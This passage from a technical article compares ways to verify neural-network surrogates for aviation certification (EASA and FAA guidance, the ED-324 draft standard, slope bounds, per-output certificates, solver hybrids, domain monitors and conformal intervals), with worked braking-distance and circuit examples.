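where *N* is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension *D* measures the flexibility of a family of yes-or-no classifiers. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with fifteen inputs, *D* is 16. With 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, its error rate on new inputs is at most 0.11 higher than on the training data. With *D* = 1,409, the number of weights and offsets in Vidot's braking network, the bound would be 0.61, which is nearly useless for an error rate. EASA notes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and that a large separate test set can give a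 bound that doesn't depend on the model's complexity. Both kinds of bound apply to an average over a distribution of inputs, so neither protects a region that the distribution rarely reaches.

Under the guidance, applicants should verify the trained model's stability over the whole operational design domain, including edge cases, and their test cases should include disturbances such as sensor noise. A slope bound would cover every input in the domain, whether it came from the coefficients of a linear model or the design of a slope-capped network. EASA considers formal methods promising for showing robustness, but says that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations" in the current state of research. That description fits the Airbus study but is too pessimistic for monotone and slope-capped networks, which have proofs that hold for every input, though only of monotonicity or the slope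 bound.

Under another objective, the applicant must show that changes made after training, such as converting a model to run on aircraft hardware, preserve the model's required properties. Rounding weights to fewer digits keeps non-negative weights non-negative, so a network that is monotone by construction remains monotone. A network shown to be monotone by a separate check may need to be checked again.

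EASA has since moved closer to binding rules. The conference paper *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that the agency proposed in November 2025. In June 2026, the agency opened comments on a third issue of the guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems (EASA, 2026). In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains.

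### The joint standard and the FAA

An international committee has been working since 2019 on a standard that both European and American authorities could accept. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, calls it ED-324, and SAE International, its US partner, calls it ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) outlines the seventh draft, which covers models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in operation, but excludes assurance levels A and B. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

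EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments on the draft standard until mid-September 2025. The committee planned to publish it in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow in June 2027.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far worked from individual applications. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes one in which Collins Aerospace replaced a slow algorithm for recommending cruising altitudes with a surrogate, a compact neural network. The FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence needed to approve the network. The function was deliberately chosen as a low-risk trial because it only advises the pilot, but the network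 still had to meet the normal requirements for its assurance level.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the joint standard focuses mainly on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency expects evidence about six characteristics: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. A slope bound is direct evidence of sensitivity because it applies to the finished model.

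The FAA's June 2026 research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, covers work from 2021 to 2024. It finds that current methods need to handle the uncertainty of machine-learning models better, and it recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, along with more research on how to monitor systems while they run. It also assesses run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the system and can hand control to a safer alternative.

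### No separate route for simple models

EASA's guidance comes closest to treating simple models differently. It allows an applicant to choose a simpler model with a larger systematic error, as long as the model meets its performance requirements. EASA's reasons are that simpler models are usually easier to train and explain, and may generalise better. But the objectives on domain, coverage and stability are no less strict for linear models or splines.

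The draft standard defines its scope by the type of learning and the consequences of failure, and does not separate simple models from neural networks. The summary of the FAA's research report also discusses AI and machine learning as a whole. A monotone spline may still be easier to verify, because its coefficients provide some of the evidence that a network's developer would need a long search to obtain.

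### Proving accuracy from known equations

A shape guarantee gives no error bound unless we also know something about the reference function. If that function solves known equations, a verifier can sometimes use them to bound the error directly.

For an aircraft that brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance *d* satisfies

d′(v) = v/2, with d(0) = 0.

Suppose a network *f* returns 0 at *v* = 0, and a verifier proves that its slope is within 0.1 of the true slope, *v*/2, at every speed up to 70 metres per second. The slope errors can then add up to at most 0.1 × 70, so the estimate is within 7 metres of the true distance throughout that range. The proof uses no reference values, so the bound holds even where there are gaps in the training data.

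A ReLU network has a constant slope on each piece, so its slope can match *v*/2 this closely only if each piece is at most 0.4 metres per second wide. That takes at least 175 pieces for a function of one input. Checking this requires a search over the whole domain, with the same difficulties as the search for the lowest slope.

Small errors in the equation can also grow. Suppose the reference function follows *y*′ = *g*(*y*) over time, where *g* has slope bound *L*. If the network starts at the right value and satisfies the equation to within ε, its error at time *t* is at most

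ε · (e^(Lt) − 1)/L.

For *L* = 1 and *t* = 10, this is about 22,000 times ε. The true error may be much smaller, but the equation residual alone doesn't prove it.

*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) cites recent methods of this kind. One uses bound propagation to certify neural operators (networks that map one function to another) over their whole domain. Another produces machine-checkable error bounds for networks that solve ordinary differential equations. Once such a proof is complete, the surrogate can run without further checks.

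### Checking each output

In earlier work, Dovelos proposed a method that checks one answer at a time. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* applies this method to other programs, including neural surrogates. The test problem is an electrode in contact with heart muscle, and the main quantity of interest is its electrical impedance. With each answer, the surrogate supplies a voltage field with the correct values at the electrode and the ground, and a current that conserves charge exactly. A separate program calculates a lower bound on the impedance from the voltages and an upper bound from the current.

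A small circuit shows why this works. A 1-ohm resistor leads to two 2-ohm resistors side by side, so the total resistance is 2 ohms. Put 1 volt across the circuit and suppose that a surrogate estimates the voltage at the junction as 0.45 instead of the correct 0.5. The power calculated from this estimate is

0.55²/1 + 0.45²/2 + 0.45²/2 = 0.505 watts.

The true voltages give the lowest possible power, so the true power is at most 0.505 watts and the resistance is at least 1/0.505, or 1.98 ohms. Now send 1 ampere through the circuit, and suppose that the surrogate splits it into 0.6 and 0.4 instead of equal halves. The power is then

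1 × 1² + 2 × 0.6² + 2 × 0.4² = 2.04 watts.

The true split also gives the lowest power, so the resistance is at most 2.04 ohms. Finding the bounds doesn't require the correct voltage or split. The two estimates were wrong by 10% and 20%, but the bounds are within 2% of the answer because they depend on the squares of those errors.

Dovelos trained networks that combine a fixed set of precomputed fields. The networks output only the coefficients, and every combination has the right boundary values and conserves charge, so every prediction has valid bounds. The bounds were at most 0.0021% wide inside the training range and between 0.3% and 25% wide outside it.

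A more flexible network, a Fourier neural operator, was harder to certify. On a grid with cells as thin as a nanometre, small errors in its predicted fields became large errors in energy, and the bounds were too wide to be useful. With a different grid, a larger network and training that measured error in energy, the bounds were 0.57% to 0.84% wide in all 12 tests inside the training range. The bounds were still valid outside that range, but wide.

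In most of these experiments, the checker took 4–15% of the time a conventional solver needs to compute both fields. If the surrogate supplies only voltages, another program has to compute the current, which takes about as much computation as solving the original problem. The method also needs complete fields, so it can't check a surrogate that returns only a stopping distance. It proves that an answer fits the stated equations, but not that the equations describe the real tissue.

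Checks like this could make approval easier. EASA says that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs.

### Letting a conventional solver keep the guarantee

A network can also give a conventional solver a head start. Suppose the simulation solves a large system of linear equations *Ay* = *b*. The network proposes a solution *y*, and the solver calculates the residual *r* = *b* − *Ay*. The error in *y* is at most

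‖r‖ / s,

where *s* is the smallest factor by which *A* stretches any vector. If the error bound is too large, the solver continues from *y* until it is small enough. A bad proposal in a region without data costs time but doesn't change the accuracy of the final answer.

The network can instead act as a preconditioner, which transforms the equations so that the solver needs fewer steps. Dovelos mentions solvers of this kind that teams of AI agents built from conventional methods and neural operators. As long as the solver tests its answer against the original equations, a poor preconditioner can slow it down or prevent it from finishing, but can't make it accept a wrong answer.

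This approach requires the solver to be available whenever someone uses the surrogate. It suits an engineering office that runs thousands of simulations, but not an aircraft whose computer can't store or run the full braking model. Even with enough memory, the aircraft would have to allow time for the slowest case. Run-time assurance is less demanding because the fallback can be a simple, cautious rule instead of the full simulation, but the monitor must detect every case in which the surrogate is unsafe to use.

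### Restricting use to the covered domain

The simplest monitor checks whether each input lies between its limits, which takes 30 comparisons for fifteen inputs. Proofs that hold only on a box, such as the guaranteed overestimate of braking distance, need a check like this to be useful in operation. But for a surrogate without such a proof, the check excludes only inputs beyond the limits and doesn't detect gaps in the training data inside them.

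A stricter monitor could divide the input space into small boxes, as EASA suggests for measuring coverage, and accept an input only if its box contains training data. With 10,000 training points and 14.3 million boxes, it would accept at most 0.07% of the domain. That may be enough if real inputs stay close to the training data. Otherwise, the aircraft will often have to use its fallback.

Closeness to the data doesn't bound the error either. The 100-metre tent in the braking example is only one metre per second from training points on both sides. To turn distance into an error bound, the engineer needs slope bounds for both the surrogate and the reference function.

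### Why conformal intervals do not cover regions without data

Conformal prediction puts an interval around the output of any surrogate. In the usual version, the engineer keeps some calibration points out of the training data. With 99 such points, the engineer takes the 90th smallest absolute error, *q*. The interval for a new input is the prediction plus or minus *q*.

The proof relies on symmetry. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration points, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This guarantee holds even if the surrogate is poor, because *q* is then larger. But if the new input comes from a region that the calibration points never reached, the 100 places may not be equally likely, so the proof no longer applies.

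For example, the best straight line for *v*²/4 between 60 and 70 metres per second is wrong by at most 3.1 metres, so calibration in this range cannot give a *q* larger than that. At 90 metres per second, the same line underestimates the stopping distance by 153 metres. In Dovelos's experiments, 90% conformal intervals contained the correct value in none of 14 tests outside the training range.

A gap inside the data causes the same problem, because the 90% is an average over all new inputs. Dovelos points out that no method can guarantee useful coverage for each input without assumptions about the distribution. Reweighting the calibration points can correct for a known change in how often different inputs occur, but not in a region that has no calibration points.

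### Proofs, knowledge and run-time costs compared

| Method | What it proves | What it needs | Cost at run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape guarantee | direction or slope throughout the stated domain | the surrogate; for an error bound, also reference values and the reference function's shape | the prediction alone |
| Local stability check | small changes near the tested points | the network's weights and a list of test points | the prediction alone |
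| Certification against equations | an error bound throughout the domain | the weights and the equations | the prediction alone |
| Per-output certificate | an error bound for one answer, wherever its input lies | the equations and complete predicted fields | 4–15% of a conventional solution in Dovelos's tests, more if the current is missing |
| Solver hybrid | an answer within the solver's tolerance | the equations and a working solver | anything from one residual check to a full solution |
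| Domain restriction | that the input lies in the permitted region | the limits or the stored data | a range check or data search, plus a fallback |
| Conformal interval | average coverage for inputs like the calibration data | calibration points from the same distribution | almost nothing extra |
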